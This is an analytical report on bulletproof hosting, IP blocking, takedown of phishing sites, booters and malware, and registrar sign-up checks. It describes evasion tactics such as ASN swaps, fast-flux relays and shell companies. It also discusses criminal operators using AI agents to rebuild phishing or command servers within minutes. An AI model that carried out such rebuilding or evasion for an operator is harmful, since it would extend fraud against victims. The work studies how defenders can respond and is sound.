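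Sommese and colleagues then opened the websites that these blocks affected. Of the 1,931 sites that responded, 510 had nothing to do with streaming, 617 were streaming sites and 804 were unclear. The 510 included the sites of a car mechanic and a nunnery, and 19 Albanian sites at one address. The 510 can't be compared with OONI's far larger total for Spain, because OONI counted every domain at a blocked address, while Sommese and colleagues counted only sites that they had inspected and found unrelated to streaming.

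The Italian snapshot also leaves out the worst accidental blocks, which had ended before it was taken. In February 2024, a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 sites unreachable. AGCOM first denied any overblocking and later admitted the error, according to TorrentFreak's *Live ‘Piracy Shield’ Data Exposed By New Platform Reveals Akamai IP Blocking*. In October 2024, a rights holder's request took down Google Drive across Italy for several hours. Italy introduced a procedure for lifting mistaken blocks that same month, but site owners can't easily use it if they don't know their sites are on the list.

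The evidence on piracy itself is mixed. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reports that researchers found some signs of a reduction but complained about the limited data. Sommese and colleagues found that 4,039 of 6,630 blocked names later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. Some operators were probably evading the blocks, though sites also change addresses for ordinary reasons. A new address doesn't help visitors whose provider also blocks the name.

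Abandoned addresses then pass to other customers. A Portuguese hosting company rented one from the German host Hetzner and lost email contact with its Italian customers. It asked for a replacement without learning that Piracy Shield had blocked the old address. A 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office, summarised by OONI, recommends leaving shared addresses off such lists and lifting each block when the event ends. LALIGA's blocks end with the match, but most of Italy's stay in place. If regulators used permanent lists against agents that rent a new server after every block, the blocks would affect the next customers to rent the abandoned addresses, while the agents kept running elsewhere.

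## Why does bulletproof hosting survive?

Someone running a fake bank's website has little use for a host that removes it within an hour, and may prefer to pay more for a bulletproof host, which ignores complaints and police requests. Between July 2025 and October 2026, American and European authorities acted against four prominent bulletproof hosts with sanctions, raids and a domain seizure. Each host kept at least part of its network running afterwards, largely because company names and network numbers are easy to replace and ordinary firms supply much of the equipment.

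### How the business works

The first bulletproof hosts were easy to spot because they ran their own networks, so a lot of abuse came from a few addresses. Other companies could block the whole network or press its upstream provider to disconnect it. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) describes how hosts adapted by renting servers from legitimate companies and reselling them, which scattered the abuse among ordinary customers' traffic.

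If the fake bank is on a resold server, the real bank complains to the ordinary host that owns the server's IP address. That host can close the server, but it may not know who the final customer is, and the reseller can rent a replacement from another company. Legitimate suppliers may not even know that their customer is a bulletproof host, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), an advisory by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in five other countries.

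Other bulletproof hosts still announce addresses under their own ASN, though they may lease the addresses and rent space in someone else's data centre. They get the ASN from an address registry, which allocates ASNs and IP addresses and is unrelated to the domain registries for .com or .nl. CISA says a host can obtain a new ASN in two to five business days and move its addresses there, so anyone who blocked the old ASN is no longer blocking the host. Blocking by ASN also works poorly against resellers, whose servers may be a tiny part of many large networks.

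Bulletproof hosts can sign leases through shell companies, and using cryptocurrency avoids the banks and card companies that might close their accounts. The owners often live where foreign police can't easily reach them, but the servers tend to be closer to the victims. SecuriTricks' *Inside the Bulletproof Hosting Network Behind 16,000+ Fake Shops* (2026) summarises research on Fibergrid, which hosted 16,700 active fake shops. Fibergrid claimed to operate from the Seychelles, but measurements placed its equipment mainly in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and other Western countries, presumably because a fast connection matters more to customers than a remote location.

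These hosts don't always refuse complaints openly. CISA reports that some demand burdensome paperwork before they will consider a takedown request, or answer from temporary email addresses. A careless host can look much the same from outside. Censys acknowledges in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that security firms usually infer that a host is bulletproof from how its network behaves over a long period. They rarely have proof of intent.

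### What MaxiDed's records showed

The best evidence on the economics is old. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica, and seized a database covering more than seven years of business. Noroozian and colleagues found that the company had no network or IP addresses of its own. It ran a marketplace where outside merchants resold servers from 394 legitimate hosts, and it took 20 percent of each sale. Customers dealt only with MaxiDed and didn't know the merchants existed.

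Listings stated which kinds of abuse they allowed. The table groups them by the riskiest activity on the list:

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Servers closed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Chained VPNs or dedicated file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
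| Link spam, gambling, unlicensed pharmacies or ignored copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet for weak machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Forging the source address of traffic, typically for attacks that overload a site | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

The steep rise in price may partly reflect more powerful machines, because the figures mix virtual and physical servers. Among virtual servers, the median price was $35 a month for listings that allowed abuse and $25 for those that didn't. For physical servers, the medians were $146 and $95.

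The higher price bought permission for abuse more than protection from closure. Before the lease ended, upstream hosts closed about a fifth of the servers where abuse was allowed and almost as many of the others, some of which customers were abusing too. Customers paid in advance and got no refund. MaxiDed charged one customer a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on, though the customer protested that the company had known what the server was for. Customers with the riskiest activities limited their losses by paying for about a month at a time, so they lost a median of six prepaid days when a server was closed early.

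About four-fifths of the servers that allowed abuse ran to the end of their lease or beyond. Blocklists missed most of them. In 2017, no list that Noroozian and colleagues checked had flagged more than 40 of 906 MaxiDed addresses, though one had flagged about a fifth of the registered domains.

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in revenue but kept only about $280,000 of it over the whole period, before paying staff or office costs. Its owners made far more, about $4.4 million, from DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through a MaxiDed account and never paid the bills. Noroozian and colleagues reason that with margins this thin, even a small rise in costs might make such a host unsustainable. That seems right for a host whose only income is rent, but DepFile's profits could have covered years of losses at MaxiDed.

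Supply was also plentiful, as customers bought only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse. Fifteen upstream hosts provided half of the servers sold for abuse, but if all fifteen had stopped supplying the merchants, hundreds of other hosts would still have been available.

### Aeza and Media Land under sanctions

On 1 July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a host based in St Petersburg, freezing its American assets and forbidding Americans to do business with it. The security company Silent Push found that a new autonomous system number (ASN), allocated on 10 July, belonged to Hypercore. By 20 July, some of Aeza's IP addresses were moving to that ASN. A customer whose command server was on one of those addresses could have kept the address through the move.

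The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November as a front for Aeza. They also sanctioned Aeza's new director and front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. Aeza had started moving its network in less than three weeks, but the governments took four months to sanction Hypercore.

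On 19 November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian bulletproof hosting company, and its director, Alexander Volosovik. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) had published clues to his identity six years earlier, when he had already been in the business for at least a decade. Britain's National Crime Agency said in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan and launch their schemes.

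Zach Edwards, an analyst at Silent Push, was less hopeful. In CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers*, he predicted that Media Land would stay online until the two networks that connected it, one of them British, cut it off. It was still online two months later. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* reports that in the week of 22 to 29 January 2026, the network was announcing about 2,048 IP addresses, hosting domains that imitated delivery companies and scanning for poorly secured devices. Some upstream provider must have been carrying its traffic. Team Cymru, which sells network monitoring, gives no comparable figures from before the sanctions, so activity may have fallen since then.

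A criminal case in Russia apparently did more damage. In late April 2026, a customer complained on a cybercrime forum that Volosovik's service had been down for several days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) links this to a Moscow court's order placing him under house arrest in a payment fraud case. The timing fits, though nobody has shown that the arrest caused the outage.

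The service that failed was a fast-flux network, which keeps changing the addresses a domain points to. Each address belongs to a machine that relays visitors to a hidden server, so closing one relay makes little difference. Volosovik had rented relays from 19 hosting companies. Intel 471 compared his customers' domains before and after he disappeared:

| Domains | Number | Share of the original group |
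|---|---|---|
| Active before the outage | 2,240 | 100% |
| Still active in June 2026 | 1,439 | 64% |
| Still on infrastructure already linked to Volosovik | 1,156 | 52% |

Intel 471 writes that about 80 percent remained operational, but that is the share of surviving domains that stayed on Volosovik's known infrastructure. About half of the original domains stayed there, which is still a lot for a service whose operator had vanished. Some of the missing domains would probably have disappeared anyway, because criminals often abandon domains after a campaign. Intel 471 suggests that someone else may have been running the service, or that customers kept using servers he had already set up.

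Another 84 domains had moved to Cloudflare. Intel 471 takes this as a sign that some customers had come to prefer an established company despite the greater risk of detection. CISA wants this shift because ordinary hosts respond to complaints. But a domain that resolves to Cloudflare may be using it only as a CDN, while its content is still hosted on a bulletproof server.

Smaller sellers quickly took over the trade. One of Volosovik's alleged resellers, known as reming, launched a fast-flux service at $80 per domain and advertised better uptime for the same price. Another newcomer, fluxy, used some of the same infrastructure as Volosovik. In July 2026, the European Union also sanctioned Volosovik, and American prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that his companies enabled more than $62 million in losses, according to emailexpert. Neither step is likely to bring him before an American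 court while he stays in Russia.

### Stark: a year of sanctions, then a raid

The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries and its Moldovan owners on 20 May 2025 over support for Russian cyberattacks. According to Tech Times, the owners had known for about 12 days that sanctions were coming, because the press had published leaked documents naming them. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* reports that another Moldovan company took over Stark's ASN four days before the sanctions, and that a new brand called THE.Hosting, run by the Dutch company WorkTitans, appeared nine days after them. ELLIO saw scanning shift from the old ASN to the Dutch one between August and October. GreyNoise observed the same migration with its own sensors.

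The sanctions did make Stark more vulnerable. They removed one of its two connections to the wider internet and left it dependent on MIRhosting, a Dutch provider. WorkTitans was also in the Netherlands, so Dutch investigators could reach the people and machines that kept the network running, and could treat supplying hosting to a sanctioned company as an offence in itself.

On 18 May 2026, the Dutch fiscal investigation service seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men on suspicion of breaking the sanctions. One of them, MIRhosting's founder, denies it. He says the equipment and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared, and that closing a legitimate company would hurt many innocent people.

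The network stayed active even after losing 800 servers. ELLIO, which records scanning with decoy machines, logged 20 attacking addresses from WorkTitans on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. Eight days after the raid, WorkTitans was still announcing 484 blocks of addresses under its ASN. But about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet, and none had come back under another ASN.

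That is a larger loss than anyone has measured for Aeza or Media Land under sanctions alone. The real effect could be larger, because ELLIO's decoys mainly detect scanning and would miss most other uses of the seized machines. It could also be temporary, since eight days is a short time to find new servers.

### Virtualine and its protection plan

In March 2026, Virtualine began selling an "additional protection plan" to customers worried about the police. If an official request arrived, it would move the customer's server to a shell company with no apparent connection to Virtualine and switch the server back on. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* also reports that Virtualine continued to host a forum where users traded child sexual abuse material after warnings from police in three countries.

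The plan gave no protection against a raid on the data centre. On 28 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized virtualine.net. Dutch police seized dozens of physical servers in Limburg, taking hundreds of virtual servers offline, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*.

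Within hours, Virtualine had posted an open letter on virtualine.org that disputed the allegations and said rebranding might take a day or less. The authorities had announced no arrests, and parts of the network remained reachable. But Silent Push noticed that few other networks still listed routes to it, which is usually a sign of serious trouble. *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, also considered Virtualine disrupted rather than shut down. In early November 2026, it was too soon to tell whether Virtualine would recover.

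A bulletproof host's survival may depend heavily on a few big customers. TRM attributes about 44 percent of Virtualine's financial flows to a single Russian drug marketplace, according to TecnoAndroid's *Virtualine, l’FBI sequestra il dominio del bulletproof hosting*. CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) reports that TRM attributes only 4.8 percent to ransomware groups. If the marketplace no longer trusts Virtualine with its data, a new domain and brand won't replace that income.

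### Would pressure on networks and registries work better?

Complaints to a bulletproof host fail by design, and sanctions alone have mostly led hosts to operate under new company names. An upstream provider can cut off a host's traffic whatever the host is called, and it may serve several such hosts. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes a single German provider as the upstream for Virtualine, Aeza and another suspected bulletproof host, Railnet. A decision by that company could have affected all three.

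Silent Push has also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their ASNs in twelve months, but the count doesn't show why they lost them or how many soon had new ones. A host that gives up an old ASN after moving could look the same as one that an address registry expelled. Stark's original ASN was announcing no routes by May 2026, but its successor was still scanning. If a replacement takes two to five business days, many of the 50 losses may have been short interruptions.

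Addresses are harder to replace than ASNs. Aeza and Stark both moved old address ranges to new ASNs, which suggests that the ranges were worth keeping. SecuriTricks values the African addresses that Fibergrid used, which were originally obtained through improper registrations, at $20 million to $25 million. Losing its addresses to a registry or leasing company would therefore probably harm a host more than losing its ASN. Taking back addresses would also cut off any legitimate customers in the same range, so the registry or leasing company would need good evidence and a way for those customers to object.

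CISA proposes that internet providers apply such pressure together by agreeing to block all the malicious address ranges under an ASN for a set period, such as 90 days. They would then ask the network or its upstream provider to confirm that the abusive customers were gone, and repeat the block if nothing had changed. The contracts under which networks exchange traffic would make this rule binding. The scheme could track a host's addresses even after the host changes its name, but it is voluntary, and one large provider that stays out could keep a bulletproof host connected.

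Upstream pressure looks most promising against hosts with their own networks and few connections, as Stark had after the sanctions. Noroozian and colleagues doubted that it would work on a reseller such as MaxiDed, which could draw on hundreds of suppliers. They thought it would be better to raise its costs or take down the marketplace itself. In the recent cases, the largest visible losses came after police physically removed servers, which they could do because the machines were in the Netherlands.

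### What an agent's operator would be buying

A bulletproof host mainly gives someone running the fake bank through an agent more time before the site is taken down. The registrar or registry can still suspend the domain, so the host is more useful for a command server that infected computers reach by IP address.

Ordering is also becoming easier to automate. OtusCloud, one of the newer services Intel 471 describes, takes orders for servers and domains through a Telegram bot, and fluxy planned an API for registering domains. Neither seller appears to have had AI agents in mind, and the customers in the published cases are people. But a coding agent with a funded wallet could probably use either system, just as it could buy from the services that sell servers to agents without identity checks.

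If MaxiDed's prices are typical, the cost needn't deter customers, since it charged only $10 a month extra for a virtual server. Reliability is a bigger drawback. Volosovik's customers lost service for days without explanation, and Virtualine's lost hundreds of virtual servers in one raid. Customers who pay in advance, in cryptocurrency, have little chance of getting a refund from a seller who is hiding from the police. They also need a backup with another company, which makes the first host less worth the extra money.

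Police may also seize a host's customer records. Dutch police say they are already taking action against Virtualine's customers, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster*. The data may not help much, according to TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*, because these hosts seldom ask for personal details and criminals hide them well. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* reports that CrazyRDP, another host whose servers Dutch police seized in November 2025, required only a username and password. Payment records and login addresses may still identify some customers. Investigators can also collect evidence long before a host closes, as they did by tapping MaxiDed's customer system for more than two years.

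An agent installed on the server could leave better evidence than the hosting account does. Its instructions, logs and the API key for its model may be on the disk, and the API key leads to an account with the model provider, which may know who pays the bill. Encrypting the disk protects this evidence only partly, because the agent needs the API key in readable form while it runs. An operator who runs the agent on a computer at home avoids leaving most of this evidence with the host. If an agent had lost its operator, investigators might find nobody to arrest, but they could still empty its wallet if they found the wallet's key on the server.

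## Does takedown still reduce harm when rebuilding takes minutes?

When a registrar suspends a fake bank's domain, anyone who opens the link later is safe from that page. Total fraud may then fall for good, fall for a few weeks and recover, or stay the same because criminals move to a rival service. Researchers have measured the effects of takedown on phishing sites, attack services and malware, nearly always in cases where people did the rebuilding. Their results help show how much difference faster rebuilding by AI agents would make.

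### Phishing sites in 2007

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed phishing sites for eight weeks. Their software took links from PhishTank, a public collection of phishing reports, and tested each site twice an hour until it disappeared. The 1,695 ordinary sites lasted a median of about 20 hours after being reported. The average was higher, at 62 hours, because a few sites stayed up for weeks.

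Moore and Clayton estimated the number of victims using publicly available visitor statistics from 20 hacked sites. On average, 21 people submitted details on the day a site was reported and 15 on the next day. In a separate sample of 414 submissions, about half were obviously fake. They therefore estimated 18 victims for a site removed within a day, plus 8 for each further day. By that estimate, a site that lasts 62 hours catches about 30 people, and removing it within a day would spare about 12 of them.

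The sample is small and old, and the estimate stops when the site disappears, so it doesn't count victims of the phisher's next site. But the sample does show that slow takedown is still worth doing, because many sites kept collecting details at a fairly steady rate until someone removed them.

About half of the reports concerned a single gang, rock-phish, which had probably already automated part of its rebuilding. Its domains led to hacked machines that relayed visitors to a hidden server. When a host removed one machine, another quickly replaced it. New domains followed removals much less closely, and the gang kept buying them even while the old ones worked. Moore and Clayton suspected that software replaced the machines while people still chose the domains, since buying domains was harder and more expensive to automate. Agents can now use registrar APIs, which remove much of that difficulty.

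The gang's domains lasted a median of 55 hours, nearly three times as long as ordinary phishing sites. Removing its machines did little by itself, and registrars and hosts rarely seemed to coordinate. The number of domains removed on a given day was almost unrelated to the number of machines removed.

### Police seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Booters are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and police believe many customers are minors. Booters are useful for studying takedowns because researchers can count the attacks as well as the websites.

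In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified 58 booter domains under .com, .net and .org alone, so customers still had plenty of alternatives. Attacks fell for a few weeks and then recovered.

Police in several countries tried a larger campaign four years later. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers its first two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Some of the researchers had helped the police identify working booters. The team visited 207 booters every Monday and hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites, which let them count visitors to those sites.

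| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already been seized in December. Their operators had become faster at the technical work but took longer to return. The last two rows cover slightly different groups of sites, but most of the delay in May apparently came before the operator bought a new domain. Some operators waited a few days to see what the police would do. An agent could shorten the two hours of technical work, but it would remove the wait only if its operator had told it in advance to rebuild without asking.

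The returning sites attracted far fewer visitors. The seized domains had together received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, according to estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, and their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 percent, though these rounded figures imply 75 to 80 percent. The earlier total also seems to include the 23 booters that never came back, so a typical returning site probably lost a smaller share of its visits.

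Attacks fell too, but only for about six weeks. Vu and colleagues used four sources, two of which rely on honeypots, machines that pose as vulnerable equipment and record attempts to misuse them. The booters' own figures cover every kind of attack, while the other counts below cover only UDP attacks, a kind booters commonly sell. The last column converts the published results of their statistical model, which allows for season and trend, into percentages.

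| Source | Weekly attacks before December 2022 | Weekly attacks after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| Alerts from customers of the security company Netscout | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

All four effects are statistically significant but imprecise. The Hopscotch result, for example, is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 3 to 62 percent. Attacks also tend to drop around Christmas, and two of the four sources recorded a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. The May seizures had no significant effect in any of the sources.

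The first wave permanently closed nearly half of the booters it hit, but attacks fell only temporarily. Small new booters accounted for much of the recovery, while the two largest, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, argues that even a short disruption is worthwhile during school holidays and at Christmas, when attacks are more common. That seems right for a service whose customers want to attack someone soon.

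Deterring customers may reduce attacks for longer than closing sites does. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

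### Lumma Stealer and Tycoon 2FA

Lumma Stealer is malware that copies saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Its developers rent it to other criminals. In May 2025, police and technology companies seized or blocked about 2,300 domains that connected the infected computers to Lumma's command servers. The main developer claimed that the authorities had also used a flaw in his server's remote management system to wipe its disks twice, but couldn't seize the server because of its location.

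Security companies disagree about how much this achieved. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. ESET (2025) found that its detections of Lumma from June to November were 86 percent lower than in the previous half-year, falling from more than 60,000 to fewer than 9,000.

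Timing alone doesn't explain the difference. ESET's earlier total averages about 10,000 detections a month, so it recorded less Lumma in six months than it had previously seen in one. June and July therefore can't have been normal months for its customers. The two companies protect different computers and count different things, and neither figure measures how many passwords Lumma stole. ESET also saw a collapse in fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate websites' tests for bots and had been a major way of spreading Lumma. Some of the fall may therefore have come from changes in distribution that had little to do with the seized domains.

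Later in 2025, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that activity then dropped and many customers moved to two rival programs, Vidar and StealC. This is the clearest case of customers moving to rivals, and they moved after the members were exposed, months after the domains were seized. Lumma's activity rose again from the week of 20 October, but the operation had become careless. New copies of the malware still contained domains that Microsoft had taken over, and relied on a single working command server.

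ESET judged in December that Lumma's best days were most likely over. That may have been premature, because Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* later described a considerable increase in Lumma activity and a move to bulletproof hosts. An increase from a low point could still leave Lumma well below its peak, so the takedown may have had some lasting effect. DanaBot, malware that police disrupted in the same month as Lumma, stayed away longer. It returned in November 2025 with rebuilt command servers, some on Tor, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). Setting up servers doesn't take six months, so something else must have kept its operators away.

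There is less evidence on Tycoon 2FA, a subscription service that let users phish accounts protected by multi-factor authentication (a code or other proof besides the password). A Europol-led operation disrupted the service in March 2026 and identified its ringleaders and some of its users, according to Computer Weekly's *Interpol obliterates cyber criminal infrastructure* (2026). Those results don't show whether the users stopped phishing, waited for the service to return or subscribed to another one.

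Computer Weekly reports that an Interpol operation neutralised more than 45,000 malicious IP addresses and servers in six months and led to 94 arrests. The number of addresses and servers neutralised is a poor measure of harm prevented, because if operators can replace each server in minutes, police could seize many more without reducing the number of victims.

### How much of the time is a site reachable?

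A simple model shows how rebuild time affects takedown. Suppose the fake bank's website stays up for an average time U before a takedown, and its operator needs an average time R to bring back an equivalent site on a new domain. One full cycle lasts U + R, and the site is reachable for U of it:

share of time reachable = U / (U + R)

The inputs below are illustrative. An uptime of 70 minutes represents a fast takedown. Six minutes is how long the agent in TrendAI's logs took to start a new command server, and two hours and 40 minutes is how long the operator took to get all his infected computers back. That agent replaced only a server, so a rebuild that also needs a new domain would probably take longer than six minutes.

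| Uptime | Rebuild time | Share of time reachable | Domains used per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 6 hours | 16% | 3 |
| 70 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes | 30% | 6 |
| 70 minutes | 6 minutes | 92% | 19 |
| 1.2 minutes | 6 minutes | 16% | 201 |

The share depends only on the ratio of U to R. If the operator rebuilds 60 times as fast, defenders have to take the site down 60 times as fast, in about 70 seconds instead of 70 minutes, to keep the share at 16 percent.

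Faster rebuilding matters much less where takedown is slow. If a registrar takes eight days to act, roughly the average the DNS Research Federation measured, a site that takes six hours to rebuild is already reachable 97 percent of the time. Cutting the rebuild to six minutes would raise that to 99.9 percent. Faster rebuilding by agents therefore mainly threatens the progress made by the companies that take sites down fastest.

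The domains cost the operator little. At $1 to $10 each, 19 a day would cost $19 to $190. Moore and Clayton used an estimate of $572 lost per phishing victim, which would buy 57 domains at $10 each, though a thief may not keep the full amount.

### What the model leaves out

The model underestimates the effect of seizing booters. After the December seizure, the sites that returned lost most of their visitors, and attacks fell for weeks. But a booter that returned 19 hours after that seizure and stayed up until the May one would have been reachable for 99.4 percent of the time in between, so the model would put the effect at almost nothing.

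Takedown still reduces harm mainly because people have to find the new address. Vu and colleagues found that three-quarters of the IP addresses that visited seized booters (DDoS-for-hire sites) had gone to only one of them, so many customers may not have known another. A popular site that listed booters closed after the first wave of seizures, and booters almost vanished from search results after the National Crime Agency asked Google to remove them. A new domain starts without the old one's search ranking, bookmarks and reputation.

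For the fake bank, the links are the bigger loss. Suppose the operator sends 10,000 text messages at 10:00, the registrar suspends the domain at 11:10, and an agent has the page running on another domain by 11:16. Anyone who taps the link in the original message after 11:10 still gets an error, so the operator has to send another 10,000 messages to bring people to the new domain. Repeating this cycle all day would keep the page reachable 92 percent of the time, but it would take about 19 batches of messages, and phone companies and mail providers may block the accounts that send them.

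A command server loses much less from a takedown than a phishing site does. Its operator can put several domains into the malware in advance, so that infected computers automatically try the next one when the first stops working, where a person might get suspicious or give up. The 92 percent figure is therefore more accurate for a botnet than for a phishing site. It also fits phishing better if only the hosting provider acts, because the old links work again once the site is rebuilt.

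An operator can also run out of accounts. At 19 domains a day, the operator would need about 570 a month. Stripe's default spending limit of $100 a month with one provider would cover only ten domains at $10 each, about half a day's supply. The operator could raise the limit, but a registrar could easily notice so many purchases from one account. Spreading them over many accounts would require more identities and payment methods, which an agent can't produce just by writing code faster.

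Some newer frauds have no fake login page to take down or rebuild. In device-code phishing, the victim enters a code from the attacker on Microsoft's real login page, which gives the attacker access to the account. The security company Huntress saw a 1,380 percent increase in these attacks in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). Huntress linked much of the increase to subscription services with automated workflows. The figure comes from one company's incidents, but it suggests that automation can help criminals carry out attacks that leave a registrar or host little to remove.

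### Who gains most from faster rebuilding?

Professional criminals can already get back online within minutes without an agent. Some booter operators kept a stock of domains and switched to a new one after a seizure. An operator with a second server running and a spare domain ready has a rebuild time close to zero, so in the model the service is reachable nearly all the time. An agent might make this arrangement cheaper to maintain, but it could hardly shorten the rebuild time.

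Amateurs have more to gain from fast rebuilding. Many of the booter operators bought a new domain only after losing the old one, and half of those who returned in the first wave then needed more than eight hours to get it working. An agent that did this in six minutes would give a careless operator some of the resilience of a careful one. Easier rebuilding could also keep some people in business. Two of the 23 operators who didn't return in the first wave openly gave up, and someone in that group wrote that police action had made the income too risky. An agent wouldn't remove that risk, so it would probably bring back more of those who left because the work was tedious than of those who feared arrest.

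### Automated takedown

Defenders can automate too. New software cut Cloudflare's median response time to reports of phishing that it hosts from 3.4 days to under an hour. Responding this quickly is easier when one company controls the content and can check it automatically.

In the model, an agent that rebuilds within minutes could cancel most of such a gain. If the operator needs six hours to rebuild, cutting uptime from 3.4 days to one hour reduces the share of time the site is reachable from 93 percent to 14 percent. If rebuilding takes six minutes, the same cut reduces it only from 99.9 percent to 91 percent. Faster takedown still disables each link sooner and makes the operator use far more domains, but the site stays online most of the time.

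Cutting the uptime from an hour to about a minute would be much harder, because it depends on how soon someone reports the page as well as how quickly the company decides. A phishing page can collect passwords before anyone reports it. If people take 40 minutes to notice and report the fake bank, software that removes it one minute later still leaves it up for 41 minutes. With a six-minute rebuild, the site is reachable 87 percent of the time. To do better, a host or registrar has to find the page without waiting for a victim to report it, as Cloudflare often does with pages it hosts.

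Caching also limits what registrars can do, because resolvers keep using a saved address for a period that the domain's operator chooses. Moore and Clayton found that an internet provider's customers could often reach a suspended domain for most of a day if the server was still running. Even a registrar that suspends a domain within 70 seconds can't delete those saved addresses. A host or CDN can still block the visitors who use them, because it controls the machine at that address. A long caching period keeps a suspended domain reachable for longer, but it also makes it slower for the operator to redirect visitors when a host closes the server.

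Software that acts within a minute also leaves no time to ask the customer, so if a bakery's site is hacked, the software may take the whole site offline before the owner can object.

### What defenders can still change

Uptime is still measured in days at many registrars and for most frauds that nobody is pressing them to remove, so in those cases it can fall a long way. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared several kinds of unwanted content and concluded that the incentives of whoever requests removal matter more than legal penalties or the methods used to resist removal. A bank has staff who look for copies of its login page, but someone who loses $60 to a fake shop may never find out which registrar to write to. For cases like that, a shared reporting service could probably save more time than faster software at the registrar.

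Where takedown already happens within an hour or so, defenders have more room to slow the rebuild than to speed up the takedown. For example, if the registrar, the CDN and the host all act at once, the operator needs a new domain, two new accounts and a new batch of messages, instead of just a replacement server.

Making buyers wait before a new domain starts working would have a similar effect. With an uptime of 70 minutes and a six-minute rebuild, a one-hour wait would reduce the share of time the site is reachable from 92 percent to 51 percent. Defenders would have to cut the uptime to about six minutes to achieve the same through faster takedown alone. An operator could avoid the wait by buying domains in advance, as professionals already do, so a delay would work only if registrars also found and suspended the spares. The associated domain checks proposed at ICANN would help with spares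 held at the same registrar.

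## Can checks at sign-up do what takedown cannot?

Takedown starts after the fake bank is online, and a quick operator can rebuild it on a new domain. A check at sign-up could prevent the purchase, or at least leave a record of who made it. Aaron reports in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that researchers at Interisle project that malicious actors registered 16.8 million generic domains in 2025, about 46,000 a day and a fifth of all those sold. The i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objects that the blocklists behind the projection overstate the problem. But even at half the projected number, registrars would have to suspend about 23,000 domains a day to keep up, which is why Aaron wants more prevention.

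### What phishers look for in a registrar

The most detailed evidence on prevention comes from Nosyk and colleagues, who studied where phishers buy their domains. They collected 534,000 phishing links from three feeds between August 2023 and January 2024, and kept about 28,000 domains that phishers had apparently registered themselves. They kept a domain only if it was at most 90 days old when it appeared in a feed and a registrar or registry suspended it within the following month.

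They then compiled 73 features of registrars and domain endings, including prices, payment methods, sign-up checks and speed of suspension. To test the checks, they tried to open accounts with malformed contact details and to put names such as facebook-login-page in the shopping cart. Only two registrars blocked the brand names. Another registrar's software recommended one such name as suitable for an official Facebook login page.

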